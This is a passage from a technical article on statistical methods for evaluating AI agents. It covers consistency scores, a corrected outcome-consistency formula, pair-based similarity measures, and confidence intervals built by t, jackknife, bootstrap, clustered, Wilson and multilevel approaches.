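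The composite covers outcomes, actions and resources. The score for outcomes, $C_{\text{out}}$, measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. Two scores compare actions, one by frequency ($C_{\text{freq}}$) and one by order ($C_{\text{order}}$). The score for resources is based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

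Here $R$ is the set of resources, such as cost, time and the number of calls to the model. If each typically varies by 17% of its mean, the score is $e^{-.17}$, or .84.

The composite gives outcomes, actions and resources a third each:

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\left(C_{\text{out}} + \frac{C_{\text{freq}} + C_{\text{order}}}{2} + C_{\text{res}}\right)$$

Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives all four scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026: .829 for outcomes, .883 for action frequencies, .815 for action order and .840 for resources. The two action scores average .849, so the composite is (.829 + .849 + .840)/3 = .839, which matches the published figure.

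The two action scores are averaged first so that actions don't make up half the composite merely because they have two formulas. This makes little difference for GPT-5.5, whose four scores have a plain average of .842. It matters more for an agent on the tracker with an outcome score of only .55, which gets .70 from the composite and would get .73 from a plain average.

Two agents can have the same composite score but different strengths. On the tracker, one agent with 80.0% accuracy and another with 66.5% both have a composite of .77. The first scores .85 for outcomes and .63 for action order, while the second scores .69 for outcomes and .77 for action order. A company that needs predictable results might prefer the first, and an auditor who has to follow the agent's steps might prefer the second. If an update changed an agent's scores from one pair to the other, the composite would stay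 the same.

The three parts also influence a ranking unequally, even when they have equal weights. Across the 15 agents, outcome scores range from .55 to .87 and resource scores only from .68 to .81, so differences in outcomes affect the ranking more than differences in resources do.

The resource score is also ambiguous. According to the *Methodology* page, it covers all runs, but the paper's appendix restricts it to successful ones. The formula doesn't specify how to average over tasks either. If resource use varies by 10% on one task and 100% on another, averaging before applying the exponential gives .58, while averaging afterward gives .64.

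Rabanser and colleagues then average consistency with robustness and with a score for how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They leave safety out, arguing that an average would hide rare but severe failures. GPT-5.5, for example, has a high safety score of .962, which is one minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. The page also gives a harm score of .400, which means that the average severity was .6. A medium violation counts as .5 and a high one as 1, so the judge model must have rated at least one violation as high.

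The study's broadest finding is that accuracy has risen faster than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench than on GAIA, where the open web offers more ways to reach an answer. The study used two benchmarks and one agent set-up for each, so these results may not apply to other agents. Testing at temperature zero may also have made the agents seem more consistent than they are in normal use.

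### Correcting the outcome score

The original formula for outcome consistency contained an error, which the group fixed in the final version after four readers pointed it out. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its $K$ runs of a task. The formula divided the sample variance of the results, $\hat{\sigma}^2$, by $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ and subtracted the ratio from one. For results that are either 1 (success) or 0 (failure), the sample variance is:

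$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\hat{p})^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$$

The ratio is therefore $K/(K-1)$ for every task with mixed results. With five runs, it is 1.25, which gives a score of −.25, but the software replaced negative scores with 0. A task on which all runs agreed scored 1, so the average over tasks was the share of tasks with unanimous results.

The published scores support this. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which appears to predate the fix, lists 13 agents with outcome scores from .31 to .77. Every score is a whole number of tasks divided by 26, rounded to two decimals (.31 is 8/26 and .77 is 20/26). Only about a quarter of two-decimal numbers fit this pattern, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

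The share of unanimous tasks is a legitimate measure, but it depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success in each run of every task would get unanimous results on 73% of tasks with three runs, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The measure also doesn't distinguish an agent that succeeds in four out of five runs from one that succeeds in two out of five.

The corrected score for a task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. Princeton University explains the fix as replacing the sample variance with the variance of the observed runs. That alone would not have been enough, because the variance of the observed runs is exactly $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, so the old ratio would be 1 and every mixed task would still score 0. The corrected score also requires a new denominator of 1/4, the largest variance that pass/fail results can have:

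$$1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{1/4} = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

The corrected score is still too high on average if the aim is to estimate how consistent the agent would be over many runs. Let $p$ be the agent's true chance of success. The observed share $\hat{p}$ varies around it with variance $p(1-p)/K$, and squaring turns that variation into an upward bias:

$$E\left[(2\hat{p}-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

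An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run has a true score of 0, but its measured score would average .20 with five runs per task and .33 with three.

The bias arises because the formula in effect compares each run with itself. For an agent that succeeds in four of five runs, pairing every run with every run, including itself, gives 25 combinations, of which 17 agree. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives .36, the corrected score. Without the self-comparisons, six of the ten distinct pairs agree, and the same calculation gives .20. This second score is unbiased because two different runs agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and doubling that and subtracting one gives $(2p-1)^2$.

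| Successes in five runs | Original | Corrected | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | .36 | .20 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | .04 | −.20 |

The unbiased score can be negative on a single task. An evaluator should keep negative values, since replacing them with 0 would push the average up again. When all tasks have $K$ runs, an evaluator can convert a published average $C$ to the unbiased average without the original data, using $(KC-1)/(K-1)$.

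The group chose the corrected formula because it wanted to describe the runs it had observed, not estimate what other runs would show. That choice is defensible if all agents have the same number of runs, but they may not. GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench, 79.5%, fits three runs of each of the 26 tasks (62 successes out of 78) but not five. Its outcome score of .829 also fits three runs, with mixed results on five tasks. Most of the accuracy figures in the older table fit five runs. If those agents kept their five runs, the formula inflates GPT-5.5's score relative to theirs.

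With three runs, the unbiased outcome score for GPT-5.5 would be .744 instead of .829, and its composite would fall from .839 to .811. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, with unanimous results on 21 tasks and mixed results on five.

The correction also weakens Rabanser and colleagues' finding that outcome consistency is the most challenging of their consistency measures. On the tracker, which uses the corrected formula, nine of the 15 agents score higher for outcomes than for action order. If all 15 had five runs per task, the unbiased formula would reduce that number to about five, so which measure looks hardest depends largely on the formula.

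Even without bias, the outcome score depends on ability, and on a single task it depends only on the chance of success. If an agent used to fail every time and now succeeds half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, although most users would welcome the change. Across many tasks, the score can distinguish agents with the same accuracy. Of two agents with 50% accuracy, one may always solve the same half of the tasks and score 1, while the other solves every task half the time and scores 0.

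### Averaging across different tasks

All the scores so far compare runs of the same task. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) also compares runs of different tasks, to find out whether an agent has a stable way of working. Its Behavioral Consistency Metric uses 9,191 traces of six agent systems repairing software.

To make different repairs comparable, the metric first reduces each trace to 12 numbers. These include the number of steps, the length of the messages, the share of steps that search, view or edit files, and the share that produce errors. A classifier then learns to predict from the 12 numbers whether the repair succeeded. A method called SHAP splits each prediction into a contribution from each number:

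$$f(\mathbf{x}_i) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{12}\phi_{i,j}$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is the predicted log-odds of success for trace $i$, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction, and $\phi_{i,j}$ is how much feature $j$ raises or lowers the prediction. The 12 contributions $\phi_{i,j}$ form the trace's profile. The similarity of two traces is the cosine between their profiles, and the metric is the average cosine over all pairs of traces from one system.

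Banerjee and Raichura computed this average over all of a system's traces (the "global" value), which mostly compares different tasks. They also computed it within each task that had at least three traces, then averaged the results across those tasks.

| System | Success rate | Global | Within task | Tasks used within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | .833 | .807 | 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | .766 | .564 | 60 |
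| GPT-4o | 25% | .814 | .897 | 4 |
| Llama 405B | 26% | .071 | .348 | 100 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | .065 | .305 | 132 |
| Llama 8B | 15% | .086 | .319 | 261 |

They conclude that the two kinds of consistency are distinct, and that the Llama systems are fairly repeatable on one task but have no stable approach across tasks. They also note that GPT-4o and Llama 405B succeed about equally often but have very different global values, though the GPT-4o figure is based on only 116 traces.

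The two columns are hard to compare because they weight tasks differently. The global value pools all pairs, so tasks with many traces dominate it, as task A did in the earlier example. The within-task value gives equal weight to each qualifying task.

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that this is a serious problem. Its runs appear more alike across tasks (.766) than within them (.564), which should not happen with a cosine if both values cover the same tasks with equal weights. To see why, scale every profile to length 1 and let $m_s$ and $m_t$ be the average profiles of two tasks. The expected similarity of two independent runs is $\lVert m_t \rVert^2$ within task $t$ and $m_s \cdot m_t$ across the two tasks. Because $\lVert m_s - m_t \rVert^2$ cannot be negative:

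$$m_s \cdot m_t \le \frac{\lVert m_s \rVert^2 + \lVert m_t \rVert^2}{2}$$

So similarity across two tasks cannot, on average, exceed similarity within them. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two values do not overlap. More probably, the 60 tasks used to compute the within-task value differ from the rest.

The same inequality makes the Llama result less surprising, because any agent that takes more steps or makes more errors on some tasks than on others will tend to have a within-task value above its cross-task value. The size of the difference may still be interesting, but to measure it properly, both columns must use the same tasks and the same number of runs per task.

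The Llama systems' global values of about .07 are cosines, which can be negative, unlike most of the scores above, so .07 doesn't mean that the traces are 7% alike. A system that split its runs evenly between two opposite profiles would average about 0, even though it has only two ways of working. In an exploratory analysis, Banerjee and Raichura sorted the traces into three broad types. The Llama traces were spread across all three, while those of the other systems were concentrated in one.

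The gap between the systems also depends on the SHAP step. When Banerjee and Raichura put the 12 original features on a common scale and compared them directly, all six systems had global values between .28 and .54, and the Llama systems no longer stood apart. They interpret this to mean that SHAP picks out the behaviour that matters for success. But SHAP contributions measure departures from the average prediction, so a system whose traces mostly depart from it in the same way will get a high value even if the traces differ considerably in other ways. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the systems, which Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge but did not test. It predicted success only moderately well, ranking a successful trace above a failed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

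Finally, all three Llama systems used the same agent software, SWE-agent, and Banerjee and Raichura caution that the comparison between models cannot separate the software's effect from that of the models. Several features, such as the number and length of messages, could easily depend on how the software formats its exchanges with the model. Running all the models in the same software, on the same tasks, would remove this problem.

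## Putting a confidence interval on the aggregate

The mean within-version similarity in the invented data is .85, based on ten tasks and five runs of each version per task. Other runs or tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval shows roughly how different, but the formula depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

If the office agent has exactly ten jobs and the ten tasks are those jobs, repeating the measurement would use the same tasks. Only the runs would change, so the interval needs to cover only run-to-run noise. If the ten tasks are instead a sample from the thousands of requests that users send, repeating the measurement would draw ten other requests. The agent is more consistent on some requests than on others, so the interval also has to cover variation between tasks.

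Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for success rates in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two sources of error prediction noise, which comes from new answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. It argues that most evaluations have to allow for both, because people care more about the ability being measured than about the particular questions.

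For ordinary scores, where each run gets its own number, the two sources add up neatly. Let task $t$ have a true score $\mu_t$, the average over endlessly many runs, and let each run's score be $\mu_t$ plus a random error. Call the variance of the true scores between tasks $\sigma_b^2$ and the average variance of the errors within tasks $\sigma_w^2$. Averaging $K$ runs shrinks the error variance on one task to $\sigma_w^2/K$. Averaging $n$ independently drawn tasks then divides everything by $n$:

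$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

The first term disappears if the claim covers only these tasks, because their true scores are then fixed numbers. If the claim covers the wider class, both terms stay, and extra runs cannot remove the first.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with pass/fail scores in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the mean by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

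The same example shows why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that always gives its more probable answer passes or fails each question every time. This removes the within-question variance but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is unchanged, and with several runs it is higher than at temperature 1. Miller advises against changing the temperature except to study the new temperature itself.

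A confidence interval can be much wider when the claim covers similar tasks in general and not only the tasks tested. In the software-repair experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the interval of 30.7% to 32.1% around the mean of 31.4% covers only run-to-run noise on the 500 tasks. The variance of a single pass/fail result is .314 × .686, or .215. The standard deviation between whole runs is one percentage point, which implies that about .05 of this variance is within tasks and .165 is between tasks. With ten runs per task, the standard error for software repairs of this kind in general is therefore about 1.8 points, and the interval is about 28% to 35%, five times as wide.

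### The interval for the example

For a claim about tasks like these ten, we need only the ten values of W. Their deviations from the mean of .85 range from −.25 (task 7) to .12 (task 8), and the squared deviations sum to .1266. Dividing that sum by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of .1186. The standard error is .1186/√10, or .0375.

A 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 2.262, the value from the t-distribution for ten observations:

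$$.85 \pm 2.262 \times .0375 = .85 \pm .085$$

The interval runs from .765 to .935. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard deviation is known exactly. With only ten tasks, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so an interval based on 1.96 would cover the true value only about 92% of the time, even if task scores were exactly normally distributed.

Each W is a true score plus the error from using only five runs per version, so the spread of the ten values already reflects both terms of the variance. The formula therefore needs no separate term for run-to-run noise, and an evaluator who adds one counts that noise twice.

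### Why pairs of runs are not independent

A claim about these ten tasks alone requires an estimate of only the run-to-run noise. The second term of the formula above does not give this estimate for similarity scores, because W is an average over pairs of runs, and some pairs share a run.

Ten runs of one task make 45 pairs. If one run double-books Dana, that single error causes low scores in all nine pairs that include the run. Treating the 45 scores as independent counts the error as nine separate observations of inconsistency, which makes the average look more precise than it is.

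The statistician Wassily Hoeffding worked out the correct variance in 1948. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single pair's score on the task and $\rho$ the correlation between two pairs that share a run. Each pair shares a run with $2(K-2)$ others and is independent of the rest, so the variance of the average over all pairs is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{K(K-1)}\Big[1 + 2(K-2)\rho\Big]$$

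The fraction in front is the naive variance, $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of pairs. With ten runs and a correlation of .25, the bracket equals 1 + 16 × .25 = 5, so the true variance is five times the naive one. The 45 pairs therefore give the same precision as nine independent pairs.

The correlation between two pairs that share a run cannot exceed one half. A pair's score can be split into the overall mean, a contribution $g_i$ from one run, a contribution $g_j$ from the other, and a remainder specific to that combination. Two pairs that share a run have only that run's contribution in common, and each pair contains two such contributions, so the shared part is at most half of the variance. At that limit, the bracket for ten runs equals 9, and the 45 pairs estimate the mean only as precisely as five independent pairs would.

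The invented data list only per-task averages, so suppose pair scores on each task have a standard deviation of .10 and a correlation of .25. With five runs, the bracket is 1 + 6 × .25 = 2.5. The variance of one version's average is .01/10 × 2.5 = .0025, so its standard error is .05. Averaging the two versions reduces this to .035, and averaging ten tasks reduces it to .011. The 95% interval for these ten tasks only is about .83 to .87, roughly a quarter as wide as the interval for tasks in general.

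In practice, nobody knows the correlation, but an evaluator can avoid estimating it by using the jackknife, which leaves out one run at a time. Say that four of five runs are alike (.95 for each pair) and the fifth differs from all of them (.70). The average over the ten pairs is .85. Without the odd run it is .95, and without any one of the others it is .825. The jackknife adds up the squared deviations of these five averages from their mean and multiplies by $(K-1)/K$:

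$$\frac{4}{5}\Big[(.10)^2 + 4 \times (.025)^2\Big] = .0100$$

The standard error is .10, whereas treating the ten pairs as independent would have given .04. The jackknife tends to make the interval too wide when there are few runs, but this is safer than making it too narrow.

### The bootstrap over tasks

Some aggregates have no simple formula for their standard error, such as a median or a 90th percentile. The bootstrap handles these by imitating a repetition of the study. For a claim about tasks in general, the procedure is:

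1. Keep each task's scores together as one unit, with its W, X and D.
2. Draw ten tasks from the ten at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the aggregate for the redrawn set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

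One redraw might contain task 7 three times and tasks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 once each, which gives a mean W of .80. Over many redraws, the 95% interval runs from about .775 to .91. The interval extends further below .85 than above it because the low scores on tasks 7 and 10 lower the mean in some redraws and no task can score above 1.

The bootstrap interval is nearly a fifth narrower than the t-interval computed from the same ten scores. The redrawn sets vary a little less than fresh samples would, and the bootstrap doesn't account for a poorly estimated standard deviation. These effects make the interval too short with ten tasks but are negligible with hundreds. For a plain mean over a few tasks, the t-interval is the better default. Miller also considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

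More redraws don't make up for a small sample. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026), a study of agents that put clinical-trial protocols into practice, used 10,000 redraws to compute an interval for the median hours that five questionnaire respondents said they saved. Five people allow only 126 different redrawn sets, and the median of each is one of the five original answers. The conclusion can also depend on the method. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), a bootstrap over tasks gave an interval of −.158 to −.008 for one difference between agent workflows, which excludes zero, while a test that randomly flips the signs of the differences gave a p-value of .056. The paper attributes the disagreement to the two methods' different reference distributions and calls the result borderline.

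### The trap in redrawing runs

For a claim about fixed tasks, keeping the tasks and redrawing the runs within each one with replacement works reasonably well for ordinary per-run scores. It goes wrong for similarity scores because a redrawn set usually contains the same run twice, and a run is perfectly similar to itself, which inflates the score.

With five runs, any two places in the redrawn set hold the same run with a probability of 1/5. If the real pairs average .85, the redrawn pairs average:

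$$\frac{1}{5} \times 1 + \frac{4}{5} \times .85 = .88$$

In general, the upward bias is $(1-\bar{s})/K$, so it is largest when runs are few and dissimilar.

The bias is more serious when two versions are compared, because it raises W but not X. Cross-version pairs join runs from different versions, so a run is never paired with its own copy. In the example, redrawing runs would raise the mean W from .85 to .88 and leave the mean X at .81, so the mean gap would appear to be .07 instead of .04. An unchanged agent, with W and X both .85, would show a gap of .03.

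An evaluator can centre the average on the right value again by skipping pairs made of two copies of the same run. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026), which links attacks on different agents to the same attacker, does this when it resamples sessions for a score based on pairs. An evaluator can instead use the jackknife, which never creates duplicates.

Redrawing tasks first and then runs within each chosen task also counts run-to-run noise twice, because the spread between task scores already includes it. In the example, with the pair variance assumed above, this would overstate the variance by about 9%, which hardly matters, but the overstatement could be substantial with two or three very noisy runs per task.

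### What published agent studies resample

A bootstrap treats the units it resamples as independent, and recent agent studies mostly resample tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples tasks instead of single attempts because attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. *RideWay* (2026) resamples its 14 held-out tasks to compute the intervals on its leaderboard. *VirtualTrialHarness* averages two repetitions of each combination, then averages over three environments, before resampling the 24 top-level cases. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) has 284 measurements from 72 software issues in one analysis, and resamples the issues. Resampling at this level supports claims about tasks in general, although RideWay's 14 tasks are few for a percentile bootstrap.

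Some studies resample different units for different results. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) resamples whole tasks for its main comparisons but single matched comparisons for some secondary ones, a difference the paper points out. Several matched comparisons can come from the same task, so these secondary results may look more precise only because the method leaves out the dependence between them.

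*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) simulates groups of agents, so the natural cluster is a whole simulation. It resamples simulations first and then agents within each one, because treating all agents as independent would ignore what agents in the same simulation share.

Banerjee and Raichura redraw single traces for their global consistency score, which averages over all pairs from one system. Drawing the same trace more than once adds a bias of less than .002, because even the smallest system has 116 traces. A bigger concern is that many traces attempt the same repair, so the global intervals are probably too narrow to apply to other repairs. For the within-task score they redraw tasks, which suits the claim, but the interval for GPT-4o (.82 to .97) is based on four tasks. With so few, a t-interval would be nearly twice as wide. Banerjee and Raichura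 tell readers not to interpret that value.

A subtler problem in Yagubyan's study is that six models worked on the same 19 tasks, so their values for a task may be correlated. Each model's own interval avoids this problem because it uses one value per task. But the interval for the overall average of .87 (.84 to .90) is about as wide as 114 independent combinations of model and task would give. If a vague request makes all six models erratic, their values for that task are partly redundant. When the values for one task correlate by $r$, the variance of the overall mean grows by a factor of $1 + 5r$. A correlation of .3 would widen the interval from ±.03 to about ±.05.

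Yagubyan acknowledges that a model with a separate effect for each task would suit the data better, but calls the simpler analysis conservative. It is conservative for comparing the models, because it counts differences between tasks as noise even though they affect all six models alike. For the overall average, however, it understates the uncertainty. An evaluator can fix this without a new statistical model by averaging the six values on each task and computing a t-interval from the 19 averages.

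### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks themselves may not be independent. Several might use the same calendar, website or code repository, and an agent that struggles with one is then likely to struggle with the others. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this. For every two tasks in the same group, multiply their deviations from the mean, and let $P$ be the sum of these products. With $n$ tasks in all, the corrected standard error is:

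$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2P}{n^2}}$$

Suppose tasks 7 and 10 of the example use the same booking website and the other eight tasks have nothing in common. Tasks 7 and 10 deviate from the mean W by −.25 and −.15. No other two tasks share a group, so $P$ is the product of these two deviations, .0375, and the correction adds .075/100 = .00075 to the squared standard error. The standard error rises from .0375 to .046. With nine groups instead of ten tasks, the t-multiplier rises to 2.306, and the interval widens from ±.085 to ±.107.

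On real data, the correction can be much larger. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic models on three question sets. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test whose questions share passages. An evaluator therefore can't know how much shared passages matter before computing the correction.

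Repeated runs of a task are a cluster in the same sense. Miller warns against pooling all the answers to all the questions into one standard error. If a developer ran each of the ten tasks a million times, the pooled standard error would be almost zero, but the developer would still know little about how the agent would behave on an eleventh task.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that implements these methods. It takes a table with one row per item and model, and computes intervals for pass/fail scores, bootstrap intervals for graded scores, and clustered bootstrap intervals that resample whole groups. For similarity scores, the user can enter either one W per task or every pair's score, with the task as the group. When all tasks have the same number of pairs, both options give the same mean and nearly the same interval.

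Miller's threefold difference came from different questions about shared passages, not from sampling the same item repeatedly, as Chandrahas says. It therefore doesn't show how much repeated runs would inflate a standard error. Chandrahas checked most of the library's routines against independent software. The check on the bootstrap is weaker because it measures how often intervals contain the true value in only 200 artificial data sets. That rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a true coverage of 93%.

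In a demonstration, Chandrahas compared nine models on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions, using only their published accuracies. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. The analysis treats the questions as independent, so any grouping among them would make the ranking less certain. Access to each model's answers would probably make it more certain, because models tend to find the same questions hard.

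### The case against normal intervals on small evaluations

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluations often have too few scores for this approximation to hold. Specialised evaluations may have only a few dozen questions, and large ones are often split into small categories that need separate analysis.

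They tested this by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates between 0 and 1 and generating 200 artificial data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less often than they should have, so switching to the bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of a small sample.

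The failures are easiest to see at the extremes. If an agent succeeds on all 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero, and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such cases in results from a 20-question test of tool use, along with intervals that extended past 100%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed success rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ tasks, with $z = 1.96$, it is:

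$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval gives almost the same answer. It starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, then updates on the data. Both methods had close to the right coverage at every sample size in the simulation, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

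The simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so the Bayesian intervals were bound to have the right average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide on small sets, but this faded quickly as the sets grew. The Wilson interval makes no assumption about which rates are likely, so its good coverage is stronger evidence than the Bayesian result.

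For grouped questions, the normal interval with Miller's correction also had coverage that was too low on small sets, because it estimates the correlation within groups from only a few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group came close to the right coverage at all sizes. Here, too, the data came from the model that the Bayesian method assumes.

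The two papers disagree less than their titles imply. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work well with thousands of questions. Agent evaluations usually have far fewer tasks, because each run is slow and expensive, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples applies to most of them.

It applies less directly to similarity scores. The simulations used right/wrong and categorical outcomes, whereas W is an average of many graded scores and is very unlikely to take the same value on every task by chance. Bowyer and colleagues also tried t-intervals for the difference between two success rates. These improved coverage, but on the smallest sets they were more than 1 wide and therefore useless. The t-interval for W in the example is .17 wide, but it is still an approximation, and none of these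 simulations shows how well it covers when graded scores are skewed.

### Scores near 1 and skewed scores

The right method depends first on the kind of score. A Wilson interval suits a score that is a share of tasks. In the example, one of the ten tasks has a gap above .10, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 2% to 40%, whereas the normal interval would run from −9% to 29%. The Wilson interval needs one yes-or-no result per task. Entering all five runs of each task as separate results would bring back the clustering problem.

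A pass/fail formula also doesn't suit an average of graded scores. Treating W as a success rate of 85% on ten tasks would give a standard error of $\sqrt{.85 \times .15/10}$, or .113, which is three times the correct value. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models made this mistake by using the formula for scores that can take fractional values.

When an average is close to 1, a symmetric interval may extend above 1, which is impossible for the average itself. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4.1-mini averaged .92 for tool order, with an interval of .85 to .99, so slightly more spread would have pushed the upper limit above 1. A common remedy is to compute the interval for the log-odds, $\ln[m/(1-m)]$, where $m$ is the mean, and then convert it back. For the mean W of .85, the log-odds are 1.735 and their standard error is .0375/(.85 × .15), or .294. The converted interval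 is .74 to .92. An interval computed this way cannot exceed 1, and this one extends further below the mean than above it because the mean is closer to 1 than to 0.

No transformation helps if all ten tasks score 1. The observed spread is zero, but the agent may be erratic on tasks that the sample missed. An evaluator can instead ask how common such tasks could be. If 26% of all tasks scored below 1, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 5% of the time. Ten perfect scores are therefore compatible with up to about a quarter of all tasks scoring below 1.

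Skewed scores cause a similar problem. Suppose the update changed the agent strongly on one task in ten, as in the example, and hardly at all on the others. A sample of ten tasks would miss every changed task 35% of the time (.9 to the tenth power). The observed gaps would then all be close to .01, and the interval would be narrow and entirely below the true mean of .04. So a nominal 95% interval could contain the true mean at most about 65% of the time. The bootstrap can't help, because it only redraws tasks already in the sample. Sampling more tasks would help, as would deliberately including those the developer expects the update to affect.

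### Multilevel models

A multilevel model, also called a mixed-effects model, describes all the scores at once and estimates the variance at each level. For pair scores, it could extend the split used for Hoeffding's formula:

$$s_{t,ij} = \mu + a_t + g_{t,i} + g_{t,j} + e_{t,ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_t$ is the effect of task $t$, $g_{t,i}$ and $g_{t,j}$ are the effects of the two runs, and $e_{t,ij}$ is the remainder. The model accounts for overlapping pairs and can handle tasks with different numbers of runs. With a term added for each agent, it could cover several agents on the same tasks, as in Yagubyan's study.

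For pass/fail results, the usual version gives each task its own log-odds of success, drawn from a normal distribution. Keller and colleagues use such models to estimate generalized accuracy, and note that the models also estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variance comes from each source. A NIST summary of the report compares the model's estimates of generalized accuracy with those from a simple average and a method without regression. For benchmark accuracy, it compares only the simple average and the method without regression, which makes sense because a claim about a fixed set of questions needs no assumption about where the questions came from.

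The multilevel model assumes that task effects follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with only ten tasks. In the example, one task out of ten accounts for most of the gap, and a normal distribution describes that pattern badly. If all tasks have the same number of runs and the question concerns a single mean, the model gives almost the same interval as the simple calculation from task averages. It is more useful when the design is uneven or crossed, or when the evaluator wants the variance components to plan the next study.

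### What the interval leaves out

All these methods estimate how much the result would vary if someone repeated the measurement in the same way, so they don't capture errors that every repetition shares. In the earlier example, the error-prone judge reported 82% of within-version pairs as equivalent instead of 90%. Adding more tasks would only narrow the interval around 82%.

A larger study can therefore have worse coverage. Suppose the scoring method overstates the mean W by .0375, which is one standard error in the example. With this bias, a nominal 95% interval from a large sample covers the true value about 83% of the time. If the developer tests four times as many tasks, the standard error halves, the same bias equals two standard errors, and coverage falls to 48%.

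Redrawing the data can't expose such errors either, because the bootstrap treats the scores as fixed. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* states that its intervals were computed without repeating the data generation, the choice of weights or the calls to judge models. When a judge scores each task separately, its random inconsistency widens an interval over tasks because it adds to the spread of the scores. A fixed preference, such as marking all long answers as alike, shifts every task's score in the same direction and adds little or no width.

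*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how well language models rate classroom teaching, has every combination of model and prompt rate the same material. This separates error that depends on the model or prompt from error that all the combinations share. A developer could use the same design by scoring the same pairs of runs with two or three judges and several sets of instructions. If the mean W changes by more than the width of its interval, the choice of judge matters more than the sampling of tasks. Even if the judges agree, they could share a mistake, so the developer also needs people to check a sample of the scores.

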